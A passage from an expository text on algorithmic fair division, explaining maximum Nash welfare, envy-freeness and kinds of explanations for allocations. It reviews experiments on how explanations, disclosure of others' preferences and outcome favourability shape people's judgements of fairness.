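| A (80) | C (20) | B (25) | 40,000 |
| B (10) | A (50) | C (35) | 17,500 |
| C (10) | A (50) | B (25) | 12,500 |
| C (10) | B (30) | A (40) | 12,000 |
| B (10) | C (20) | A (40) | 8,000 |

The program therefore gives A to Ana, B to Ben and C to Cleo. Economists and computer scientists call this rule maximum Nash welfare. Multiplying protects people with low scores better than adding does, because one very small number makes the whole product small. The overall size of anyone's numbers also doesn't affect the result. Doubling all of Ben's points would double the product of every division, so the program would still choose the same one.

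A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022) note in *Hide, Not Seek* that this standard is appealing partly because each person judges the shares only by their own preferences, so nobody has to decide whether a good matters more to Ana than to Ben.

The division fails by this standard because Ben and Cleo both envy Ana. Ben gave 50 points to Ana's share and 30 to his own, while Cleo gave 40 to Ana's share and 35 to the share Cleo received. But no division of these goods is envy-free. Ana will envy whoever has A unless she has it herself, and if she has it, Ben and Cleo would each need both B and C to avoid envying her. Ben also gets less than a third of his points, though no division gives all three at least a third of theirs. Every division except the chosen one leaves somebody with 20 points or fewer.

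Caragiannis and colleagues, who proposed the rule for indivisible goods, showed that it guarantees a weaker property. According to *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022), the result is always envy-free up to one good, meaning that any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share. The result is also efficient, since no other division would make one person better off without making another worse off. Among rules that depend only on how much people value their own shares, this is the only one that guarantees freedom from envy up to one good. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that no other such rule can guarantee it up to any fixed number of goods, however large.

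In this example the guarantee does not benefit Ben. Ana has only one good, and if it were removed she would have nothing for him to envy. Any division in which everyone gets one good would meet the guarantee for the same reason, including the one with a product of 8,000. An organisation could truthfully advertise the guarantee to Ben, but this would give him no reason to accept B.

### Three explanations for Ben

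Ben could receive this rule explanation:

> "Each of you spread 100 points over the goods. For every possible division, the program multiplied together the points that the three of you had given to your own shares. It chose the division with the highest result, but you may still prefer somebody else's share."

Ben learns the standard and the general method without seeing Ana's or Cleo's points, but he can't check the explanation without them. In this case he could not tell from the result which rule the program used, because the chosen division also has the highest total, 145 points, and the highest minimum, 30 points. If the program had added the points, a false claim that it multiplied them would fit the result equally well.

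An outcome explanation would be more specific:

> "You received B, which you gave 30 points. You gave A 50 points, but Ana gave it 80 and gave only 10 to each of the other goods. Swapping with her would have raised your score from 30 to 50 and cut hers from 80 to 10. The product of everyone's scores would have fallen from 84,000 to 17,500."

Ben now knows what somebody else would have lost if he had gained. In terms of fairness theory, this explanation shows that the program could have given him A and gives a reason why it should not have. It also reveals all of Ana's points.

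Everyone had the same 100 points to distribute, so the points measure only how important A was to each person compared with the other goods. Ana gave A eight times as many points as B, while Ben gave it less than twice as many. Telling Ben that Ana wanted A more than he did would be a shorter explanation, but the points don't support it. If A were a medicine that Ben urgently needed and Ana merely liked to have, each could still have assigned the points this way. An honest explanation would include this limitation, because it is one of the better grounds for objecting to the rule.

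A "what if" explanation could be very short:

> "If you had given 83 points to A, 10 to B and 7 to C, you would have received A. With 82, 11 and 7 you would still have received B."

This shows Ben how close he came but doesn't explain why the threshold is there. It also shows him how to get A by exaggerating. If he reported 83, 10 and 7, he would gain 20 points, measured by his real priorities, and Ana would lose 70.

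Whoever writes a "what if" explanation chooses what to vary. Ben would also have received A if Ana had given 50 points to A, 40 to B and 10 to C. An explanation that varies Ben's own points suggests that he is responsible for the result, and he may blame himself, as some rejected job applicants did after an adequate explanation. One that varies Ana's points may make him resent her.

### Cutoffs and lottery numbers

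School places are a case where a very short explanation can be enough. In a common procedure, families list schools in order of preference, and each school ranks children by priorities such as having a sibling there, with a lottery number to break ties. The places are then filled in rounds:

1. Each child applies to the first school on his or her list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the highest-ranked applicants it has room for and rejects the rest.
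3. Rejected children apply to the next school on their lists, where they can displace children with a lower rank.
4. The rounds stop when there are no more rejections to deal with.

Every full school then has a cutoff, which is the rank of the last child admitted. If all children have the same priority, the cutoff is a lottery number. A family might learn that their child drew number 412, that their first choice admitted children up to number 305, and that their second choice admitted up to number 530. They can check that the second choice is the right result, because this procedure gives every child the highest school on their list whose cutoff they meet.

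The cutoff sums up everyone else's claims in one number per school, so the family learns almost nothing about any other child. A lottery number also shows that nobody judged the child less deserving, which may spare the family some of the self-blame that a detailed assessment can cause.

But the family can't tell from the cutoff why it fell at 305, since that depended on how many others listed the school and where else they could go. They also have to trust that the draw was random and that the school did not secretly admit number 600. And the method needs a rule that ranks applicants in a single order, which the product rule does not do. The points Ben needed to get A depended on how he spread his other points and on what Ana would have received instead.

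### Answering "why not give it to them?"

People who are unhappy with an allocation often have a particular alternative in mind. A nurse might ask why her colleague Marta couldn't work the second Saturday. A contrastive explanation answers a question like this by comparing the decision with the alternative. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'*, developed a program that produces such explanations for the division of tasks, where each task costs each person something, such as time. It works as follows:

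1. The program simulates a negotiation in which team members take turns to propose who does what. Everyone rejects a proposal if they expect to do better by holding out.
2. It reasons backwards from the end of the negotiation to find a division that everyone would accept, and proposes that division.
3. If somebody suggests an alternative, the program simulates the negotiation that would follow from it.
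4. It shows this negotiation to the person who objected. The negotiation ends in a division that costs him or her at least as much as the original.

In the hospital, the explanation would show the nurse that Marta would refuse the Saturday shift, what would happen next, and that the nurse's own rota would end up no lighter. Zahedi and colleagues prove that such an explanation always exists if the program knows everyone's true costs. They assume that people object because they have only a rough idea of their colleagues' costs and can't think through every alternative.

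To test the program, the researchers asked 38 students to imagine dividing up work in a restaurant kitchen and a class project. Most thought the program's division was fair. Those who preferred an alternative rated three explanations from 1 to 5 for how understandable and convincing they were. One stated only that the other team members would not accept the alternative and that it might not improve the team's performance. Another listed everybody's costs for every possible division.

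| Explanation | Kitchen: understandable | Kitchen: convincing | Class project: understandable | Class project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Simulated negotiation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The bare statement was easy to understand but unconvincing. In the class project, which had more tasks, students found the negotiation more convincing than the full list of costs, although the negotiation was harder to follow. Only a minority of an already small group gave ratings, and nobody had to do the work. In a second study, 40 graduate students saw only the negotiation and found it moderately convincing, so part of its advantage may have come from being compared with weaker explanations. Neither study recorded whether anyone withdrew an objection.

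### Generated justifications

A program can also justify a decision by listing its merits. Suryanarayana and colleagues' program starts with properties that researchers consider desirable in a decision rule. It keeps those on which the chosen outcome does at least as well as every alternative, ranks them by how far the outcome leads the alternatives, and presents up to three.

They tested this on voting rather than on the division of goods. Each of the 465 participants played one of 29 voters choosing between three brands of cereal. The winner was never the participant's first choice, and the participant's bonus was smallest if the winner was their last choice. Some participants saw the program's justifications, some saw justifications that other people had written and voted for, and some saw none. They measured acceptance by asking participants to rate from 1 to 5 whether the winner was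 "rightfully elected".

Both kinds of justification raised acceptance and satisfaction. They closed 13% to 22% of the gap between the average rating without a justification and the maximum of 5. The effect was larger when a participant's last choice had won, which fits the earlier finding that explanations matter most after bad outcomes. The program's justifications did about as well as the human-written ones, and they did more to reduce the share of participants who thought another brand should have won.

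In two pairs of elections in the experiment, the votes were identical and only the winner differed, yet the program could generate true statements in favor of either winner. Participants never learned which rule had decided the election, so they read an argument for the result rather than an account of the procedure. Applied to Ben's case, the same method could produce an explanation that his division has the highest product, total and minimum, but omits that he gets less than a third of his points.

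*A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) describes an algorithm that justifies an outcome by searching for a minimal set of fairness principles, applied to particular cases, that together rule out every other outcome. Such a justification must do more than show that the winner has some merits, although people can still reject one of the principles.

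Some divisions look wrong even though people accept each of the principles they follow from. The Shapley value, a rule for sharing money that people earn together, is a well-known example. It pays each person the average amount they add to the group across every order in which the members could join. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, illustrate it with one person who has a right-hand glove and two who each have a left-hand glove. A pair is worth $12 and a single glove is worth nothing. The owner of the right-hand glove completes a pair in four of the six possible orders and gets $8, while the other two get $2 each. To many people, it seems unfair that one glove earns its owner four times as much as another.

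Nizri and colleagues' program breaks the problem into parts in which the fair share is obvious. The glove example has three:

| Part | Right-hand glove | First left-hand glove | Second left-hand glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right-hand glove and the first left-hand glove make $12 | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| The right-hand glove and the second left-hand glove make $12 | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Only one pair is possible, so all three give back $12 | −$4 | −$4 | −$4 |
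| Total | $8 | $2 | $2 |

In an experiment with 630 people, the average fairness rating with this explanation was 5.32 out of 7, higher than with any of the alternatives except the same breakdown without the accompanying sentences. Adding the sentences made no significant difference, so the breakdown seems to be the main reason for the higher ratings. Another alternative was a general description of the Shapley value from Spliddit, a website that offers fair-division algorithms. Ratings were lower in the examples that included negative amounts, which Nizri and colleagues prove are sometimes unavoidable.

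The participants were judging a division between other people, so the experiment measured how fair it seemed to onlookers. Someone who gets $2 from the division may see it as less fair. The method also becomes unwieldy in larger groups, because the number of parts in the explanation can roughly double with each extra person, reaching as many as 1,023 for ten people. Nizri and colleagues suggest showing people only the parts in which they receive something, or letting them ask for more parts until they are satisfied.

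Nizri and colleagues' program fills in fixed sentences, which makes the text repetitive but ties every statement to the calculation. A language model could write more naturally and answer follow-up questions, but it would need the actual calculation to work from. Somebody would also have to check the text against the calculation, because a fluent explanation to Ben can include a reason that played no part in the division.

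### Replacing a policy that is hard to explain

All of these methods assume that someone can state the rule. Some allocation algorithms learn their policy by trial and error, and even their developers may struggle to describe it. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* by building a simpler rule that behaves similarly.

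In one study's game, a manager divides a common pool of up to 200 units between four players each round. The players decide how much to keep and how much to put back, and whatever they put back grows by 40%. If they keep too much, the pool runs out. Equal shares rewarded players who put nothing back, and the pool usually collapsed. When shares were proportional to past contributions, a player who once gave nothing got nothing from then on. The researchers trained a neural network to act as manager, using simulated players that imitated people. Groups under this manager earned more than groups under either simple rule.

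When Koster and colleagues studied the learned policy, they found that it shared more equally when the pool was large and shut out players who gave little, but only for a few rounds. They captured much of this in a formula:

share = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's part of all contributions in the last round)

R is the size of the pool, and w = (R/200)^22 determines how equal the shares are. When the pool is full, at 200 units, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units w is about 0.32, and at 180 it is about 0.10, so shares depend almost entirely on contributions.

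In the first comparison with human players, the formula produced about as much money as the learned policy and divided it more equally. The researchers then retrained the network on more data and ran a larger comparison, with 80 groups of four under each manager. Players earned somewhat more in total under the new network, but the money was divided less equally. They still rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again, which is a measure of acceptance in the sense of intention to use.

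The experiment can't show that the explanation caused the difference between the two groups, because the rule and the results also differed. Players under the formula read how the manager would respond to a full or an empty field of flowers, which stood for the pool. Those under the network read only that the manager aimed to make all players as much money as possible, a message that Koster and colleagues deliberately made less informative. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment would need to give some players the full explanation and others the less informative one under the same rule.

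The explanation was also less precise than the ratings suggest. Players read that the manager would tend to give to everyone when there were a lot of flowers. A player who saw 180 flowers out of 200 might well expect nearly equal shares, but the manager divided about 90% of the pool according to the last round's contributions. Players rated how easy the policy was to understand, but nobody tested whether they could predict its allocations.

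Still, the explanation described the rule in force. An organisation that kept using the neural network but gave people the explanation of the formula would be describing a different program. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the same problem in networks where people share several small, overlapping pools with their neighbours, and examines whether a learned policy can be reduced to simpler rules there too. Such rules would have to account for each person's position in the network as well as the state of the local pool.

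### Other people's data

The best explanation for Ben discloses Ana's points. On a hospital ward, a similar disclosure could do real harm, because requests for time off can point to an illness, a religion or a custody dispute. A nurse may have a good claim to know why she has to work every Friday night, but her colleague may have an equally good claim to keep his chemotherapy private.

Leaving out names and numbers does not always keep people's data private. If Ben knows the rule and can see who got what, he can work out that Ana gave A at least 1.67 times as many points as B, because otherwise a swap between them would have raised the product. The "what if" explanation reveals far more, although it doesn't mention Ana. From the two sets of points in it, Ben can calculate that she gave A between about 7.5 and 8.3 times as many points as B. The true figure is 8. People who can ask a program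 repeated "what if" questions can reconstruct much of their colleagues' data.

An organisation can reduce the damage in several ways. In a large group it can give totals, such as nine people asking for the same weekend, though totals protect nobody in a team of three. It can publish cutoffs where the rule produces them. Zahedi and colleagues designed their contrastive explanations to disclose no more about other people's costs than the objection requires. In their simulations, however, explanations got longer when people underestimated their colleagues' costs, and shorter when people knew the true costs of more colleagues. Secrecy can therefore make explanations more necessary and more revealing. The organisation could also let an independent person inspect all the data and confirm that the program followed its rule. Ben would have to trust the inspector, and he would still not know why he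 got B.

Withholding information can also make people more content with their shares. *Fair Division through Information Withholding* (Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal method for finding a division in which nobody envies anybody as long as a few goods stay hidden. In the example, hiding A would be enough, because Ben would see Cleo with C and Ana with nothing, and would prefer his own share to both.

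In the later experiment in *Hide, Not Seek*, Hosseini and colleagues asked 360 people to imagine that they were pirates, showed them how the captain had divided the loot, and let them keep their share or swap it for somebody else's. They treated a wish to swap as a sign of envy. One group saw divisions in which some goods could be hidden, and two groups saw everything. When another pirate's share was actually worth more, people in the first group swapped about a third as often as those in the other two. Participants could earn a bonus for collecting valuable goods, so many in the first group were accepting a worse share that they would probably have refused with full information.

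Secrecy was harmful even for people who had done well. Among people who already had the most valuable share, the group with hidden goods swapped 4.5 times as often as one of the two groups that saw everything, but not significantly more often than the other. They also took longer to decide and found the questions harder. It would be harder to hide goods from Ben than from the pirates, who were told that missing goods might have been lost at sea. Ben gave A 50 points, so he knows that it exists, and only two other people could have it.

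## Explaining the rule and explaining the result

Hiding goods made the pirates more content with poor shares. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead gave people more information. They used a program to divide real food among small groups, showed everyone how the program worked and what each person had asked for, and then let the groups change the division.

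### Dividing food in three stages

The study had 71 participants in 23 groups of two to seven people. Each group shared out items such as crisps, fruit drinks and chocolate bars, worth $1 to $5 each, and participants kept what they got. The division came from Spliddit, which used the same product rule as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Participants entered their points without talking to each other. The study then went through three stages, with the same survey after each:

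1. Bare result: participants saw who got which items.
2. Explanations: they saw a step-by-step diagram of the rule, followed by a table of everyone's points for every item, with each person's share highlighted.
3. Outcome control: each participant tried out changes on a laptop, which displayed the effect on everyone's points. The group then discussed the division in person and could change it.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that their own share was fair and that the group's division was fair. The survey did not ask whether they accepted the division, so the closest measure of acceptance is whether a group kept the division when it could have changed it.

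Lee and colleagues separated people whose first rating was 6 or 7 from those whose first rating was 5 or lower. The table shows the averages from their appendix. The rows for everyone are averages of the two groups, weighted by size.

| | Bare result | After the explanations | After the chance to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, first rated 6 or 7 (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, first rated 5 or lower (27 people) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
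| Own share, everyone | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's division, first rated 6 or 7 (28 people) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's division, first rated 5 or lower (43 people) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| Group's division, everyone | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

After the explanations, people who had been satisfied lowered their ratings, and people who had been dissatisfied raised theirs. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time. In the rows for everyone, which avoid this problem, ratings of people's own shares fell slightly and ratings of the group's division rose slightly.

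The increase in the third stage is larger and appears in every row, but people who were satisfied at the start ended up almost exactly where they began. For them, the chance to adjust the division only made up for the decline the explanations had caused.

Every group went through the stages in the same order, and there was no control group. By the third survey, participants had spent up to about an hour on the problem, got to know each other a little and answered the same questions twice. To show how much these things mattered, the study would have needed some groups to discuss the division without seeing the table, or to answer the surveys without any explanation. The appendix gives no significance tests for the changes.

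### Why the rule did not persuade people

Participants rated both explanations together, so the evidence on the rule explanation alone comes from interviews. Many participants understood the diagram and later used it to make sense of the table. But they said the diagram by itself had not made them trust the program or think the result was fair.

One likely reason is that participants couldn't apply the rule without knowing everyone's points. Spliddit's guarantees were also modest. In groups of three or more, it promised each person at least three-quarters of their maximin share. To find this share, a person divides the goods into as many piles as there are people, making the least valuable pile as valuable as possible. The maximin share is the value of that pile. Ben valued the three goods at 50, 30 and 20 points, so his maximin share is 20 and Spliddit would guarantee him 15 of his 100 points.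 Knowing this would do little to help him decide whether 30 points is fair.

Lee and colleagues also write that Spliddit guarantees envy-freeness in groups of three or more. No method can guarantee this when goods can't be divided, as Ben and Cleo's envy of Ana shows. If the diagram gave participants the same impression, part of the rule explanation was false, and anyone who envied another person's chocolate had good reason to doubt it.

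### What people learned from the table

Some participants had invented their own explanations when they had no information about the others. One woman who received most of the items wondered whether the other person had let her have them because she was a woman. The table showed that he had only wanted certain kinds of food. Another participant received her first choice and the item she liked least. She thought this was fair once she saw that she had given the unwanted item 50 points and the other person had given it none. In cases like these, the table raised ratings because it corrected people's mistakes about the facts.

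Explaining the result lowered ratings when it revealed an inequality that people had not suspected. Participants who got their first choice often assumed that everyone else had too. One thought the division was fair until he saw that another member's total was about a third of his own. In the interviews, 30 people objected to uneven totals, although Lee and colleagues warn against using such counts to measure how common a view is.

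The totals don't reliably show who did well. Someone who puts all 1,000 points on a chocolate bar and gets it has a total of 1,000, while someone who gives 125 points to each of eight items and gets three has 375 and may be just as happy. The table also showed that some participants had spread their points and others had concentrated them. One participant said strategy shouldn't make such a difference to what people got.

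Eight participants discovered that they disagreed with the program's definition of fairness. One wanted the smallest possible gap between the highest and lowest totals. He had not objected when he read the rule, and noticed the problem only when he saw the division it produced.

The table showed both who got what and how much everyone wanted it, and these two kinds of information may have different effects. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, varied them separately in another experiment with imaginary pirates. Participants thought their shares were fairer when they could see everyone's share, but less fair when they could also see how much the others valued the goods. Yet seeing these valuations also made them less likely to choose a swap that would benefit them at another pirate's expense. A designer who relied only on the fairness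 ratings would hide other people's preferences, which might make people more selfish.

### Why adjusting helped when most groups changed nothing

Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed the division. But many participants tried alternatives on their laptops and found that they couldn't improve one person's share without making somebody else's worse. This resembles the contrastive explanations that Zahedi and colleagues generated, except that participants chose the alternatives and made the comparison. In terms of fairness theory, they could check for themselves whether the program could have acted differently.

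However, the laptop displayed each alternative in points, so participants were judging the division by the program's own measure. Someone who thought that everybody should get the same number of items could confirm that this would lower the point totals, but not that point totals were the right thing to compare.

In discussion, participants gave reasons that the points didn't capture. One participant wanted an item for a flight, and another immediately agreed that she should have it. A woman who had missed out on her favourite item appreciated someone offering her two others, even though she didn't want them. Such kindness is closer to interpersonal justice than to outcome control. The third stage combined trying out alternatives, talking face to face and having the power to decide, so it is unclear from the study which of these raised the ratings.

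### Self-blame and deference to the numbers

Twelve participants thought that the people who had entered the points, not the program, were responsible if anyone was unhappy with the result. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". The points did affect the result, but participants had not chosen the rule, and they entered their points before they saw the diagram that explained it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the design of the table encouraged self-blame, because it showed the points and the result but none of the algorithm's steps in between. Ratings of fairness can therefore rise because people don't blame the program, whether or not it is at fault.

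Seeing the numbers also made it hard for some participants to challenge the result. In one group, a person who had received a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more, and both agreed. When a third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall, the recipient felt uncomfortable, and the group left the division as it was. In another group, a woman who was unhappy with her item didn't feel able to complain because everyone could see that she had ranked it second.

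In the first of these groups, the two people most affected had agreed on a different division from the program's. Because the group is among the 18 that changed nothing, it looks from the outside as if its members accepted the program's division.

### Dividing chores by discussion

Lee and Baykal's *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017) found that people often disagreed with Spliddit's results. In the first study, 55 people used the program to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game. About 30% rated their own result 4 or lower out of 7, and 36% rated the group's result that low. About two-thirds considered an even distribution essential, by which they often meant equal amounts of money or work, but the program was designed to satisfy people's preferences.

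In the second study, 103 people divided chores and then did them. The chores included washing dishes, mopping a floor and sorting 80 academic papers. Sixteen groups divided the chores using Spliddit and 17 did so by discussion. People rated their own chores at 6.0 on average after a discussion and 4.76 after using Spliddit, and the gap was larger when they rated the group's division.

Lee and Baykal expected people who knew more about programming to view the program more favourably. The trend was in the opposite direction, though it fell just short of statistical significance. They suggest that participants with more programming knowledge had expected their inputs to influence the program's result and were disappointed, or that they knew more about the limitations of software. The finding gives little support to the idea that people will accept an algorithm once they understand the technology,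 although knowing about programming is not the same as knowing Spliddit's rule.

The groups that talked had more information as well as more control. They heard what the others wanted and could volunteer, object or compromise, while Spliddit users could not see the others' preferences or change the result. In the later food study, people got the information first and the control afterwards, and most of the increase in ratings came when they got control. That fits the results for chores, but the effect can't be attributed to control alone, because of the order of the stages and because discussion was combined with the power to change the result.

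### Explaining a disappointing grade

In a study of grades, a rule explanation seemed to help and further detail seemed to do harm. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), studied 103 people on an online course who had written an essay and given it a grade themselves. Other learners then graded the essay, and a program adjusted the result for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to see one of the following:

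- the final grade only
- the grade and an explanation of how the program adjusted for bias and accuracy
- the grade, the explanation, the individual grades from other learners and the adjustments to them.

Learners then answered questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they found it, and how much they trusted the other learners to grade them fairly. Kizilcec combined the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the learner's own.

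| | Grade only | With explanation | With explanation and individual grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners who read the explanation trusted the system about as much as satisfied learners did. Disappointed learners who also saw the individual grades trusted it no more than those who saw only the final grade. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail confused people or drew their attention from the procedure back to the bad grade. Learners may also have reasonably trusted the grading less if their peers had given the same essay very different grades.

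These results are less secure than the pattern suggests. The 103 learners were split across six combinations, so each average is based on about 17 people. The explanation also closed the gap partly because satisfied learners who read it reported less trust than those who saw only the grade. Kizilcec treats this difference as no effect. The reported tests compare disappointed with satisfied learners at each level of detail, rather than disappointed learners across the levels.

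Grades are also not a shared resource. One learner's high grade takes nothing from another, so the individual grades could not show a disappointed learner that a higher grade would have left someone else worse off. A learner with a low grade may suspect a harsh grader, and the explanation addressed that suspicion. But someone who received one packet of crisps wanted to know what the others had asked for, which the diagram of Spliddit's rule did not show.

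### Explanations on a digital labour platform

In *Transparency Fallacy*, Mirbabaie, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on people who regularly find work through an online platform. They recruited 234 workers through Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and sent them to a mock platform that offered up to three short studies. A loading bar appeared while an algorithm supposedly picked suitable studies.

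Mirbabaie and colleagues divided the workers into four groups. The control group saw only the list of studies. The second group also saw how long each study would take and how many points it would earn. The third group saw the list with a rule explanation, which described how the algorithm monitored workers and matched them with studies, and had to tick a box to confirm they had read it. The fourth group got both the study details and the rule explanation. Workers then rated overall fairness and completed Colquitt's scales for distributive and informational justice.

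| | Overall fairness (1 to 7) | Distributive justice (1 to 5) | Informational justice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.76 | 3.48 | 3.17 |
| Time and points | 4.86 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Rule explanation | 4.87 | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| Both | 4.95 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

Giving workers the time and points raised their ratings of distributive justice by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The rule explanation alone made almost no difference to ratings of informational justice, which it should have improved most. Workers who got both kinds of information rated informational justice higher than the control group did, but the test across all four groups was not significant (p = .076), so the difference may be due to chance. Ratings of overall fairness hardly varied between groups.

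Workers probably did not overlook the rule explanation. In a separate check with 119 people, the version of the platform with the explanation scored 5.0 out of 7 for transparency, compared with 4.2 for the control version. People can evidently find a system more transparent without finding it fairer.

The experiment is a weak test of how a rule explanation affects people with a grievance, because hardly any of the workers had one. They were all offered the same studies, so none lost out to another, and explanations tend to matter most after a bad outcome. Workers also saw the time and points for each study, but this did not explain the outcome, because they did not learn why they had been given the study or what other workers got. The rule explanation used technical terms such as "algorithmic matching", which Mirbabaie and colleagues acknowledge may have been hard to follow.

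It was also untrue, since no algorithm had chosen the studies. Workers learned this only at the end, after many had praised the algorithm for being objective and some in the control group had written that they had no reason to think it was unfair. Workers who trusted the algorithm more also rated overall fairness higher, with a correlation of .57. In *Judging in the dark*, Xiang, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a related shortcut among food delivery riders in China. Riders without clear information about the algorithm judged its fairness by what they could see of how it distributed rewards and work, as fairness heuristic theory predicts.

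The rejection counts don't match the ratings. In the group that saw only the time and points, 19 of 56 workers rejected at least one study, compared with six in each of the other groups. Mirbabaie and colleagues do not test this difference, and it is hard to interpret because the group that got both kinds of information saw the same time and points. Some workers may have used the information to decide that a study wasn't worth their time. If so, disclosure made the distribution seem fairer but also led more people to reject studies.

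### Which explanation answers which complaint

These studies disagree about whether explanations help, partly because participants had different complaints. On the hospital ward, a nurse's complaint might be any of the following:

| Complaint | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| "Somebody was biased or careless." | A rule explanation, if the procedure really does prevent or correct this |
| "Why did Marta get that weekend off and not me?" | An outcome explanation that includes Marta's claim |
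| "There must have been a better rota." | A chance to try out alternatives |
| "Is this extra shift worth my time?" | The hours and pay, before she agrees to it |
| "This is the wrong way to share out weekends." | A decision about which standard to use |

The first answer rests mainly on Kizilcec's small study of grades. The second and third rest mainly on the food study, where people had far less at stake than a nurse does. In both studies, the answer also depended on what the facts turned out to be. An outcome explanation can correct a false suspicion or confirm a true one. If Marta got the weekend off because the manager likes her, a truthful explanation should make the nurse less willing to accept the rota.

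No explanation can settle the last complaint. Suppose three people each have 1,000 points and there are two possible divisions:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Product | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 700 | 650 | 300 | 136.5 million | 400 |
| Division 2 | 500 | 480 | 450 | 108 million | 50 |

Spliddit's rule selects the first division, but the participant who wanted the smallest gap would choose the second. That participant and a supporter of the rule could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which division is fair. They might not have known they disagreed until they saw the numbers. Lower ratings after an explanation can therefore mean that people understood it.

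When Lee and Baykal's participants divided chores by discussion, each group could choose its own standard. Some went by what people liked doing, others by who was quickest at a task, and one group gave everybody a long chore and a short one. These agreements were not necessarily impartial. One participant who took the lead said this let her have her pick of the chores, and people who tended to lead discussions were especially likely to think discussion produced a fairer division than the program. A hospital has usually chosen the standard before a ward nurse sees her rota. A full explanation would let her say exactly what she objects to, but she would still need someone with the authority to change it.

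## How much depends on getting what one wanted

A nurse who says her hospital allocates weekend shifts unfairly may have a considered view of fairness, or she may be annoyed about working on Saturday. A colleague may call the same system fair only because he got Saturday off. Outcome favourability, or whether people got what they wanted, affects opinions of algorithms so strongly that some researchers design their studies to avoid its influence. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose standards of fairness for a credit-rating system. The researchers did not tell them how the system had rated them, so that they would not judge it by their own result.

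### Passing and failing at random

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured the effect of getting a favorable outcome by assigning good and bad outcomes at random. Their 579 participants worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read about a new algorithm that would decide which workers received a qualification for better-paid tasks. Some saw that it made errors about equally often for everyone, while others saw error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with similar gaps by age and race. Each worker then entered an ID number and was told whether they had passed.

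Workers rated the fairness of the process on a scale from 1 to 7. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points on average, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. Workers who passed under the biased algorithm therefore tended to rate the process about 0.6 points fairer than workers who failed under the unbiased one.

Openness about the algorithm made no significant difference. Half the workers read that the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked and how accurate it was, and the other half read that it published nothing. Openness helped an estimated 0.11 points more after a fail than after a pass. The margin of error runs from about −0.33 to 0.55, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit for people who failed. It is also a weak test of explanations, because workers didn't get to read the published details.

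Unequal error rates lowered the ratings by about half a point more when the organisation published its methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that a claim of openness may lead people to expect a fairer process.

The result also mattered less to workers with more than a bachelor's degree, whose ratings were nearly the same whether or not it favored them. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that education helps people think beyond their own interests. But only 70 workers had such a degree, and they may have needed the better-paid tasks less.

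### Four allocations in Germany

The most direct test for allocation is an online experiment by Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*. They analysed answers from 929 adults in Germany, who were close to the general population in age, gender and education. Each participant went through four imaginary allocations, in random order: tasks at work, working-time models, allotment garden plots and kindergarten places. Each allocation worked as follows:

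1. Participants read about the situation and rated how relevant it was to them and how far it was a job for a human or a machine.
2. They told an AI system what they wanted and answered questions about their circumstances. They then waited while 40 other people, who did not exist, supposedly did the same.
3. They saw no explanation, a short one or a long one, depending on their group.
4. They learned whether they had received the option they wanted or an alternative. Everyone got what they wanted in two of the four allocations, which the researchers chose at random.
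5. They rated the decision and the system.

The short explanation named the factors the system considered. For tasks at work, these were the person's preferred task, experience, qualifications and working style, which the system weighed against available capacity and each job's requirements. The long explanation described the optimisation method and included a diagram of a neural network and a table of how many participants had preferred each option. Esch and colleagues expected the short version to work best, especially after a bad result, because too much detail might overwhelm people.

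The study measured acceptance with three questions about stated agreement, intention to use with three more, and procedural and distributive justice with Colquitt's scales. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when people got what they wanted.

| Measure | Scale | Difference | Difference as a share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive justice | 1 to 5 | 1.44 | 36% |
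| Procedural justice | 1 to 5 | 0.83 | 21% |
| Acceptance | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 17% |
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 16% |
| Intention to use | 1 to 7 | 0.86 | 14% |

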